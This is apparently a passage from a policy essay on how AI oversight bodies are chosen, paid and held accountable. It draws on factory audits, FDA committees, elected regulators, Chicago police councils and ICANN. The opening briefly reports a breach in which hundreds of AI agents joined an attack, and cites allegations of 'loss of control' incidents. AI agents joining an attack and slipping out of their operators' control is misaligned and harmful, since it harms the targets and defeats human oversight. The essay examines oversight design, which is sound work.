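Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit went to OpenAI as outside reviewers to investigate the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI at first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR's August 2026 report found that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

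Three people could not read that much material in the time they had, so they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents. They acknowledged in the report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". According to Mother Jones, one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said that researchers lack good methods for understanding what many agents are doing when they work together. More days on site would have let the three read more of the material themselves, but would not have supplied those methods.

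The investigators published their findings and were open about the weaknesses of their work. But OpenAI decided whether they could come and for how long, and the investigators could not require it to allow a seventh day. The EU's scientific panel, by contrast, can prompt a regulator to use its legal powers.

An invited investigation also covers only the incident the company chooses. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are even partly right, a careful study of one incident would give little idea of how often such incidents happen. A state suing a company can ask a court to order it to hand over documents, while an evaluator has to negotiate for them.

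### Who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how to choose and pay inspectors comes from factory audits. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in its air and water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

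The system's rules required audit teams to hold relevant degrees and be recertified every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type. So some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

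Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit this type of audit. Random selection put 233 of them under the new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

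- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

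The researchers measured accuracy by subtracting the college's reading for each pollutant from the auditor's and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings. They averaged these scores separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. Auditors scored zero if they matched the colleges exactly and below zero if they reported too little pollution. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average payment at 45,000.

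Under the old rules, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. When the colleges repeated the measurements, they found that 29 per cent of the auditors' reports falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. A survey about six months after the last audits found that the plants' average pollution had also fallen by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the old system, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. Honest reports exposed these plants to the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for readings far above the limit.

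Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms reported more truthfully at plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from changed incentives, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Because all four changes took effect together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. A higher fee without repeat measurements leaves room for bribes, and repeat measurements are less effective if auditors still profit from a reputation for leniency. Some evidence, though not from random assignment, suggests that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. The reform did not address plants that avoided the audit altogether, and roughly three in ten filed no report in a given year under either set of rules.

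### What an AI audit could copy

Almost the whole design would work for the city's welfare system. A state could keep a list of qualified auditors, collect a levy from every agency that uses such systems, and assign an auditor to each agency by lot. A second team could recalculate a fifth of the results from the same logs. If the first auditor found equal error rates for honest men and women, and the second found 5 per cent for men and 11 per cent for women, one of them would have to explain the discrepancy.

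Evaluations of the most advanced models are harder to check, because there is often no single result for a second evaluator to reproduce. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the evaluators would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that different ways of analysing one set of benchmark scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. A second evaluator who arrived at 1.4 would not have shown that METR was careless or dishonest. A bonus for accuracy would in practice reward evaluators for agreeing with one another, which could discourage the most original of them.

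Another team could still check parts of such an evaluation by running the same test on the same version of the model, or by recounting incidents in the same logs. This would catch invented or selective results, the main problem in Gujarat, and evaluators could still disagree about what the results mean.

Random assignment also requires enough inspectors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. OpenAI chose four assessors with different specialities, and one of them, METR, also works inside Anthropic. Assigning so few at random would change little, but it may become worthwhile as the field grows.

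Paying from a central pool seems the easiest part to adopt, because it doesn't require many inspectors or an agreed reading. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

### The kind of tie matters

Inspectors can have financial ties to a company other than their fee. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has committees of outside experts who vote on new drugs and declare their financial interests, so researchers can compare members' votes with their interests. Genevieve Pham-Kanter did so in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) for nearly 1,400 members who served between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members who had no ties, those with ties only to the company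 whose drug was under review had about one and a half times the odds of voting for it, and those who sat on an advisory board of that company alone had about five times the odds. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias.

The comparison suggests that a rule treating all ties alike would miss the difference between an adviser who works for only one company and one who works for the whole industry. It doesn't prove that the ties changed anyone's vote, because a drug company may recruit advisers who already like its products.

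In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) later examined non-scientist members active in advocacy groups that drug companies help to fund. They note that the FDA has paid less attention to these members' conflicts of interest than to those of its scientific members. An AI oversight body could make the same mistake if it checked whether its engineers owned shares in AI companies but not who funded the charities its lay members came from.

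Evidence from the FDA's drug committees also casts doubt on one of the AI companies' precautions. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes talks about preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also give each evaluator an exclusive tie to one company, and exclusive ties were associated with favourable votes at the FDA. A waiting period before an evaluator may take a job with a competitor would address much of the worry about trade secrets. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include "cool off periods" and the disclosure of conflicts, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

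Accenture has business with Anthropic beyond its fee. The two have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's criteria, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), rule out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but their joint business would suffer if a damning report made clients lose confidence in Anthropic's models.

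Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and he thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Such work can still make models safer, but the public should not count it as independent oversight.

METR is more independent of the companies it evaluates. It took no payment from Anthropic for its November report, although it used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data (Bot Mutiny). In August METR announced funding commitments of about $71 million, which make it easier to turn down a company that offers poor terms.

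### Laws and an accord that leave the choice to the company

Illinois was the first US state to require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers. The governor signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026, after the House passed it 110 to 0. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. The audits begin in 2028 and apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have yearly revenue above $500 million.

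Under the law, the developer hires its own auditor (Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*). The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the safety framework that the developer wrote and published, so the developer also has a large part in setting the criteria. The plants in Gujarat chose their auditors too, but they did not write the pollution limits.

The law's rules on reporting the findings are stronger. The public gets a redacted summary, while the full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Hunton's account is less clear on whether the state receives the unredacted text. If officials saw only the summary, they could not judge what the company took out. The attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, which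 is 0.6 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered.

TechNet, an industry association, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's sponsor in the House, Daniel Didech, answered that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work (CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*). His answer addresses the supply of auditors but not the lack of agreed standards. TechNet has a point, but it is a better argument for writing standards before 2028 than for having no audits.

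The 2025 versions of two California bills would involve the state in vetting inspectors. SB 813 would let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency that lists them publicly and takes complaints about them. Either bill could keep out the worst inspectors, but developers could still pick whichever of the rest suited them.

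The White House accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is less demanding. It is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agrees to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who reports to a committee of the company's own board. The accord names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI audits and would gain from a stricter rule, but the question is fair, since nobody in this arrangement rechecks the auditors' work as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

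Such a loose standard can also make a company's stronger promises easier to forget. On 16 November OpenAI presented its agreements with the evaluators Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as supporting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements plausibly meet the accord but fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. He still welcomes them because nobody forced OpenAI to let the evaluators in.

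### Secrets and the people who may see them

The companies have serious reasons to limit access. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive. The companies also fear that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. Giving an outside group access can also weaken security. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

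However, the facts that show risk are often ones a company wants to keep secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November report, saying that it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give others "a roadmap" for going faster and so increase the risks that worried METR (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). His argument is plausible, but outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction was made for this reason or to spare the company embarrassment.

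Evaluators have therefore sought the right to describe what is missing. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and Apollo Research made a similar right an essential condition of its work at OpenAI. An evaluator can also assess redactions on the public's behalf. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted text and assessed how much was redacted and the reasons given. This is useful, but Anthropic had chosen METR as the reviewer. A public authority that received every full report, as Illinois may do, could make the same assessment without the company's invitation.

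The evaluators had to bargain for these rights. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later. Reuters' sources said that on 5 October both companies still wanted strict editorial control over publications. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 15 October Anthropic had agreed that it could not veto METR's findings. An established evaluator with its own money can hold out for such terms, but a newcomer may have to accept whatever the company offers.

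METR soon used its freedom to publish a judgment that a company with a veto would have been tempted to remove. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

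## Boards elected by citizens

Many auditors owe their jobs to the company or agency they inspect. If an oversight board is elected, its members are chosen by the public rather than by the vendor, the welfare department or the mayor who bought the AI system. Voters can also remove a member at the end of a term.

Most of the evidence comes from older elected offices in the United States. Some states elect the commissioners who set electricity and telephone prices, most elect trial judges, and many California cities elect a treasurer. Chicago elects councils to oversee its police.

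### Why a separate vote might matter

Besley (2002) points out in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* that if politicians simply follow the typical voter, electing a regulator should produce much the same policy as having a governor appoint one. The governor also needs votes, and far more people pay electricity bills than own power companies.

Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, explain why a governor may appoint regulators who favor the industry over voters. A citizen has only one vote for governor to cover many issues, such as taxes, schools and crime. Regulation matters too little to change most people's vote, but the power company's owners care about it a great deal. A candidate who promises them a friendly regulator can therefore gain their support and lose hardly anyone else's. Both parties have the same incentive, so the industry may get a friendly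 regulator whichever party wins.

When voters elect a commissioner separately, they are deciding on little besides regulation, so a candidate who sides with the power company cannot make up for it with a popular policy on schools. Besley adds that the same logic holds when companies can donate to campaigns.

The argument also applies to the city that scores welfare applications. If the mayor appoints the oversight body, few people will vote for a mayor based on who sits on it, but the vendor and the welfare department have strong views about who should. If the body were elected separately, candidates would have to tell voters what they thought of the scoring system.

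### Lower bills and more power cuts

Besley and Coate tested the argument on 40 states that kept the same method of choosing utility regulators from 1960 to 1997. They compared long-run electricity prices after adjusting for each state's costs, economy and population, and for changes that affected every state in a given year. Households in states that elected their regulators paid about $60 a year less, in 1992 dollars. Power companies in those states also passed less of any change in their costs on to customers.

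Lower prices may come out of shareholders' earnings, which many voters would think fair, but a company that expects low prices also has less reason to invest in its network. Besley and Coate found more power interruptions between 1984 and 1997 in states with elected regulators. Besley calls this evidence only suggestive, but it fits Werner Troesken's history of American gas companies, which he cites. Troesken found that local regulators were tempted to lower prices to win popularity once a company had sunk its money into the business. Households see their bills every month, while the effects of missing investment may appear years later, under a different commissioner.

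None of the 40 states switched methods, so the comparison could not show how prices changed after a state began electing its regulators. Even better data could not entirely rule out that the states that chose elections differed in other ways that also kept bills down. Besley mentions that consumer groups tended to be more active in states that appointed their commissioners, a difference that would tend to lower bills in those states instead.

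Earlier research, most of which compared states at a single point in time, found less of an effect. Kenneth Costello concluded in a 1984 review, quoted by Besley, that the method of selection "probably makes little difference to the average ratepayer". Later studies mostly support Besley and Coate. One found lower telephone rates in 1985 in states with elected commissioners. Another found that electric companies in such states had worse bond ratings, which suggests lower profits. The market value of life insurers doing business in California fell sharply after the state's voters decided to elect the insurance commissioner.

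However, several studies found the opposite for one kind of price. Since 1996, a new American telephone company has been able to rent the established company's wire to a customer's home, at a price the state commission sets. The established company usually wants a high rent, and its competitors want a low one. *Do Elected Public Utility Commissioners Behave More Politically than Appointed Ones?* (Quast, 2006) cites three studies that found higher rents in states with elected commissioners, who therefore seemed to favour the established company.

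Quast's explanation is that customers notice their own phone bill but never see the rent one company pays another, so an elected commissioner gains few votes by keeping the rent low. She might even raise it to placate a company she has annoyed by holding down retail prices. This is a conjecture, but his results also suggest that elected commissioners behave differently when few people are watching. In the 117 decisions on rents he examined from 1996 to 2004, about a fifth of them by elected commissions, elected Democrats tended to set higher rents than elected Republicans, while party made little difference among appointed commissioners. For retail prices, party mattered only among appointed commissioners.

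An AI oversight body would make some decisions that the public notices and others that it doesn't. If the board suspended the welfare department's AI system, newspapers would report it the next day. Hardly anyone outside the department would notice if the board let the vendor test the system on an easier set of old cases.

### When public opinion is wrong

Besley and Coate study a case in which voters know they want a lower bill. Voters are less equipped to judge whether a statistical model works. In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole study officials who know more than the public and can either use that knowledge or pander, by choosing what voters currently believe is right instead of what the officials know is right.

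Suppose a board must decide whether to suspend an AI system, and the public's first opinion on such questions is right 60 per cent of the time. An unelected expert always knows the right answer but acts on it only 80 per cent of the time, because she sometimes follows an aim of her own, such as helping a former employer. An elected member who wants above all to keep her seat does whatever the public favours, so she is right only 60 per cent of the time, however much she knows.

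If the public is right 80 per cent of the time and an expert makes the right choice only 60 per cent of the time, an official who follows public opinion does better than the expert. Whether insulating experts from voters helps therefore depends on how much the public knows about the question and how far it can trust the experts' motives. Maskin and Tirole expect the public to do worse on technical questions and better on familiar ones, including those largely about basic values.

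The full model has two decisions with an election in between. A member who badly wants to stay in office panders on the first decision, then does as she likes on the second because she faces no further election. The table shows the results of the model's formulas for the two sets of numbers.

| Who decides | Public right 60%, expert 80% | Public right 80%, expert 60% |
|---|---|---|
| The public, by referendum | 1.2 right decisions out of 2 | 1.6 |
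| An official who never faces election | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| An elected official who panders | 1.4 | 1.4 |

An elected official who panders is never the best choice. Elections do better if the official cares more about the decision than about keeping her seat, because she then acts on her own judgement and voters replace her if they think she chose wrongly. With the first set of numbers, this raises the average to about 1.63, only slightly above the insulated expert's 1.6. The gain is small because voters are often wrong and so also dismiss some good officials.

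Elections do much better still when voters learn in time whether the official was right. Suppose she values keeping her seat twice as much as getting her way on the first decision. If voters have a better than even chance of finding out before the election whether she was right, her safest course is to choose correctly, even when she would have preferred something else. In the first example, this raises the average to 1.8 right decisions out of two.

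Maskin and Tirole see this as a reason to have independent evaluators, such as the US General Accounting Office, report on the performance of elected officials. They tentatively suggest that the evaluators should not be elected, because elected evaluators might also tell voters what they want to hear.

In Maskin and Tirole's model, an official must spend time and money to discover the right answer, but needs only to know what the public thinks in order to pander. An elected member of an AI oversight board therefore has less reason than an appointed one to work through a scoring system's logs, and more reason to look at a poll. Maskin and Tirole conclude that elected officials are poorly suited to technical decisions. A member who needs votes will also side with the majority even when its small gain imposes a large loss on a few people, so Maskin and Tirole prefer unelected officials where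 that danger is high.

The model leaves out reappointment and campaign donations, both of which are important in practice. Many real appointees have a minister who can refuse to reappoint them, whereas the model's unelected official answers to nobody. Without donations, the model cannot show whether an AI company would find elected or unelected officials easier to influence.

### Which tasks suit elected members

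In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini prefer an independent official for technical work in which ability matters more than effort, or when nobody can be sure that the person in charge has the necessary ability. The working-paper version favours elected politicians when the task needs little specialised skill, when the public's preferences may change, or when a good decision means weighing several policies together and compensating the people who lose.

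By these criteria, the oversight of welfare scoring involves two jobs. Working out the error rates for honest men and women is technical, and a popular candidate with no statistical training could easily get it wrong. Deciding whether the system catches enough fraud to justify investigating so many honest people requires little technical skill once the figures are available. Opinion on that question may change, and the city may owe something to the people it wrongly delayed. However, Alesina and Tabellini call the best arrangement ambiguous for tasks that divide burdens and benefits between groups.

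In the working paper, Alesina and Tabellini also favour politicians only where small, powerful interests do not have large stakes, whereas Besley and Coate recommend an election because the power company has so much at stake. They disagree less than they seem to, because Besley and Coate compare an elected regulator with one whom politicians appoint to please the industry, while Alesina and Tabellini have in mind an official who is independent of politicians. An appointed AI board would gain little from its expertise if the mayor chose its members to suit the vendor.

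### Longer sentences before a vote

An approaching election can affect judges' decisions about individuals, even when elections are infrequent and usually easy to win. Trial judges in Pennsylvania, for example, serve for ten years and then face a yes-or-no vote without an opponent. American trial judges usually keep their seats.

Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, examined 22,095 Pennsylvania sentences from the 1990s for aggravated assault, rape and robbery. Judges in the same district face voters in different years, which helps separate the effect of an election from general changes in sentencing. Huber and Gordon adjusted for the recommended sentence, the defendant's age, sex and race, the use of a weapon and any guilty plea. In one version of the analysis, they compared each judge's sentences with that judge's other sentences.

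Judges about to face an election gave sentences around three months longer than judges who had just won one, a large difference given that the median sentence was about 12 months. Across all the cases, Huber and Gordon attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment to approaching elections, depending on the estimation method.

They attribute the pattern to what voters hear about judges. If a judge gives a short sentence and the offender commits another crime, newspapers report it, and police unions or victims' groups may campaign against her. An excessive sentence attracts less attention, since nearly every prisoner complains that the punishment was too severe, and proof that a punishment was wrongful usually takes years to emerge. Because voters know little about judges, one publicised case can decide an election. A Chicago judge lost in 1986 after acquitting a man accused of attacking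 a police officer.

Better information can change the public's reaction. Huber and Gordon describe an experiment in which almost everyone who read a newspaper account of a sentence wanted a harsher one. Far fewer people thought the sentence too lenient after reading a detailed account of the court proceedings.

Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, also used data from the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, but found that as an election approaches, judges with a record of severe sentences become milder and those with a record of light ones become harsher. By contrast, Huber and Gordon had found that even the most punitive judges in their sample grew somewhat harsher.

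Both studies agree that the date of an election affects how long people spend in prison. Neither establishes which sentences were right, and judges early in their terms may have been too lenient. But two people who committed the same crime should not get different sentences because one judge faces a vote next month and another in nine years. An elected AI board that heard individual appeals would create a similar risk for welfare applicants.

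Elections may also lead judges to favour the weaker side. Maskin and Tirole cite research by Besley and Payne, who found that workers filed more employment discrimination charges in states where judges had to win re-election. Besley and Payne attribute this to the judges' incentives, since elected judges probably award more generous damages. Most voters are workers who can imagine bringing such a case, but few expect to be tried for robbery.

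### City treasurers and the cost of debt

A city treasurer's work is closer to the technical side of AI oversight. When interest rates fall, a good treasurer replaces expensive debt with cheaper debt, much as a homeowner refinances a mortgage. Most voters would never know if a treasurer missed the chance. In California, an elected treasurer has to live in the city and usually must not have a criminal conviction, but needs no knowledge of finance. A city that appoints its treasurer can choose someone with experience, including someone who lives elsewhere.

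Whalley (2010), in *Elected Versus Appointed Policymakers*, first compared borrowing costs in 301 Californian cities, measured as yearly interest payments divided by outstanding debt. Cities with appointed treasurers paid 17 to 31 per cent less than those with elected ones. Their residents were also richer and better educated, which could make the cities safer borrowers, so Whalley adjusted for such differences. As a further check, he compared cities with appointed and elected clerks, who do not manage debt, and found no clear difference in borrowing costs after the adjustments.

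He then made a more convincing comparison, using 36 referendums that 31 of the cities held between 1996 and 2006 on whether to appoint the treasurer instead of electing one. Ten of the proposals passed. Cities where a proposal narrowly passed were probably much like those where it narrowly failed, so a later difference in borrowing costs is likely to come from the switch to an appointed treasurer. This method gave a saving of 20 to 29 per cent, although ten successful referendums are not many. The published article, *Elected versus Appointed Policy Makers* (2013), puts the saving at 19 to 31 per cent and, according to Chicago Policy Review's *IOU*, covers 352 cities.

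In the 2010 version, a typical estimate of the savings was more than $10 per resident a year, or about $300,000 for a city. Most of the savings came from refinancing old debt. Whalley found no similar improvement in how cities sold new debt, where banks that donate to campaigns have the most to gain from a friendly treasurer. He therefore credits the appointed treasurers' skill and effort rather than greater resistance to lobbying. His data do not separate skill from effort, so it is unclear how much a test for candidates would help.

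Whalley warns against applying his result to less technical work. The result is consistent with the lower electricity bills under elected regulators, because voters can see a high bill but not a missed opportunity to refinance. Checking an AI system is like the treasurer's job in this respect. If a board never looks for the frauds the system missed, the public will have no way of knowing.

### Campaign money in Arizona

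When a technical board is elected separately, few people follow the race, and the company the board regulates may be one of the few organisations willing to spend heavily to influence the outcome.

Arizona's voters elect the five members of the Arizona Corporation Commission, which sets prices for Arizona Public Service (APS), the state's largest electricity company. In 2014, groups that did not reveal their donors spent millions of dollars to help two Republican candidates, who both won. APS refused for years to say whether it had provided the money. In 2019 its parent company, Pinnacle West, disclosed that in 2014 it had given more than $10 million to political groups, some of which had been active in the commission race.

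In 2017 the commission approved higher prices for APS. This doesn't show that the company bought the decision, because regulators of all kinds often grant power companies' requests for increases, and APS had good reason to support candidates who already agreed with it. But a company that helps choose its overseers can capture them without anyone making an improper promise. Members who hope to run again also know how much the company can spend for or against them.

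Voters later elected critics of APS to the commission, which cut the company's prices in 2021. By then the company's political spending had become an issue, so the disclosure probably helped the company's opponents. The separate election that Besley and Coate recommend works only if voters can tell which candidate is on the industry's side, and secret donations made that harder in 2014.

Large technology companies could spend money to influence elections to an AI board. A city-wide race for an unfamiliar office might cost very little by their standards. Limits on donations would help, but outside groups can often spend independently of a candidate. At a minimum, voters would need to know before the election who had paid for the advertising.

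### Georgia's voters reject two commissioners

Georgia shows that voters can punish an elected regulator when they feel the effects of its decisions. The state's Public Service Commission, whose five members are elected statewide, had approved a series of price increases for Georgia Power, the main electricity company. Residents were also worried about how much electricity new data centres would use. In November 2025 two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, unseated the Republican commissioners Tim Echols and Fitz Johnson, each by a wide margin.

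Democrats did well in other states on the same day, so electricity prices may not explain the whole result. Still, the race came unusually close to the conditions that Besley and Coate describe. Voters voted separately for the regulator and could check its record against their own bills.

The defeated members stayed in office until the end of the year. In December the commission unanimously approved about 10 gigawatts of new generating capacity for Georgia Power, mainly to supply data centres. If the newly elected members had already taken their seats, they would have been two members out of five, but they could have questioned the company in public and recorded their opposition.

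Power stations operate for decades, and a later commission cannot easily undo such a decision once construction is under way. The voters had removed two of the people responsible, but this did not affect the most important decision of that winter. A rule could have prevented this by requiring the commission to leave major new commitments, except in emergencies, until the winners took office. An elected AI board would need a similar rule, because an outgoing majority could otherwise approve a ten-year contract for a scoring system that the voters had just rejected.

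### Chicago's police district councils

Chicago probably has the closest existing model for a board of elected lay overseers. Under a 2021 ordinance, residents of each of the city's 22 police districts elect a three-member council for a four-year term. The members need no professional qualification and receive a small monthly payment. They hold regular public meetings, collect residents' views on policing and pass them on to the police and the city.

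The councils cannot discipline an officer, rewrite police policy or order the department to open its files, which puts them close to the advice end of the scale from advice to veto. Their most important power is their indirect influence over who sits on a citywide commission of seven. They send representatives to a committee that nominates candidates, and the mayor chooses the members from those nominees. The commission can set some police policies, and it draws up the shortlist when the city needs a new police superintendent.

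The first elections took place in February 2023, on the same day as the vote for mayor. A little over a third of the city's registered voters voted. Without the mayoral race, turnout would probably have been lower. Several districts had no more candidates than seats, so voters there had no real choice. The police union supported candidates in some districts, which the ordinance allowed. Any group with members and money can do the same, and the group that an elected body oversees often has the strongest reason to organise.

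The first commissioners nominated through the elected councils took office in 2024. An interim commission had already produced the shortlist from which the mayor chose the current superintendent. The councils have given residents a regular place to question local police commanders, but it is hard to credit them with changes in police conduct, because Chicago's police have also been under a federal court order to reform since 2019. Voters will get their first chance to judge sitting council members in the 2027 election.

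Chicago's arrangement is modest, but it gives lay members work they can do. A resident does not need statistical training to report that officers in her district keep stopping the same young men. Similarly, a welfare applicant could tell an AI board that investigators had visited her three times and found nothing. The board would still need the city's records, and someone able to analyse them, to find out whether her experience was typical.

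### Would voters notice a bad welfare system?

Electricity bills reach nearly every household, but the welfare system's errors affect only a small part of the population. An honest applicant who is investigated knows only about her own case, so she cannot tell that the system flags women more often than men. Most voters never apply for welfare, and a separate election would give them more influence over the board without giving them any reason to learn about the system's errors.

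Voters would be more likely to hear about the opposite error. If the board suspended the system and a newspaper then found a man who had collected benefits under three names, the members would have to defend themselves at the next election. They might therefore prefer to be too strict, especially towards the end of a term, like the judges in Huber and Gordon's account.

Suppose the welfare department asks to double its investigations from 1,000 to 2,000 a year. The extra 1,000 files have lower scores, and only 50 of them involve fraud. The city could truthfully announce that it was catching 250 frauds a year instead of 200, but it would probably not mention that it was also investigating another 950 honest people. A board member who approved the request could campaign on the additional frauds caught, while one who opposed it would have to explain error rates to people the system had never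 affected.

Some voters might still reject the plan if they saw both figures. Ordinary citizens can understand the question of whether it is fair to investigate 950 honest people to find 50 frauds, and Maskin and Tirole expect the public to do relatively well on questions of this kind. It is harder to get the figures to voters in time. An independent auditor could publish them every year in the same form, including the results for men and women and a check of low-scoring applications. If the last report came out a month or two before the election, candidates would have to respond to it.

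Even with perfect figures, a majority of voters may decide that catching any fraud justifies investigating honest applicants, particularly when the voters don't have to show an investigator their own bank statements. A legal limit on how many honest people a system may flag would give applicants some protection that did not depend on winning an election. The limit would have to come from a body that voters could not easily punish for enforcing it, such as a court.

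## Who would vote, and choosing members by lot instead

A city that wants to elect an AI board already has a register of voters, but a company that sells a hiring tool or a chatbot in a hundred countries has customers and users rather than an electorate. Someone would first have to decide who could vote for a board to oversee such a system, and that choice could largely determine who wins.

### Citizens, users or everyone affected

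The citizens of the developer's country would be the easiest electorate to organise. Their government already keeps electoral rolls, and it can enforce the board's decisions against a company on its territory. But if the vendor of the city's fraud-scoring system operates from abroad, voters in the vendor's country would choose the overseers of a system that will never score them, and the city's welfare applicants would have no vote.

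If an AI system's users elected its oversight board, the electorate could span countries, and the company's list of accounts could serve as the voter roll. But people affected by the system who don't use it would have no vote. The users of a welfare system, for example, are the officials who read its scores, while the applicants never log in. A chatbot can also affect people who never open it, such as a job applicant whose CV a recruiter asks it to rank.

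Giving a vote to everyone the system affects seems fairest. *The Public Voice, Legitimacy, and ICANN* (2001), by the NGO and Academic ICANN Study, starts from the principle that people affected by a decision should take part in making it or have someone represent them. The principle is hard to apply because the effects have no clear boundary. In the city, the system affects the 10,000 applicants, the taxpayers who pay for fraud, and the people who never apply because they fear an investigation. The city could list the applicants but not the people who were put off applying. For a general-purpose model, the affected group may include most people in the world, and there is no register of them.

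The same researchers point out that the public's claim to a vote depends on what an organisation does. The public doesn't normally choose the directors of a private business, but an organisation that exercises public influence usually has to answer to the public in some way. A company whose software helps decide who gets welfare is somewhere in between.

### The ICANN election of 2000

In October 2000, internet users around the world elected five directors of the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian nonprofit that manages internet names and addresses. ICANN had begun work two years earlier, as the US government gave up direct control of these functions. The Carter Center, an American organisation that observes elections, monitored the vote and described it in its *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections for Five Seats* as the first election of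 its kind.

Anyone with an email address and a verifiable postal address could become a member for free. Applicants registered on ICANN's website between February and July. ICANN then sent each of them a personal identification number by post, to check that they were real people at real addresses. Members had to enter the number on the website before they could vote, and they voted by ranking their region's candidates. A committee appointed by ICANN's board nominated some of the candidates, and others could get on the ballot with the support of at least 2 per cent of their region's members. The election's designers considered making candidates pass a technical quiz, but decided to rely on the voters' judgement.

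ICANN expected about 20,000 registrations at most. It received 176,837, of which about 33,000 proved invalid, according to the NGO and Academic ICANN Study. A late rush, much of it from Asia, overwhelmed the server, and nobody knows how many people gave up. Many of the letters ICANN sent to registrants never arrived, perhaps partly because it addressed them all in the Latin alphabet. Of the hundreds of millions of people who could have registered, 76,183 activated their membership and 34,035 voted.

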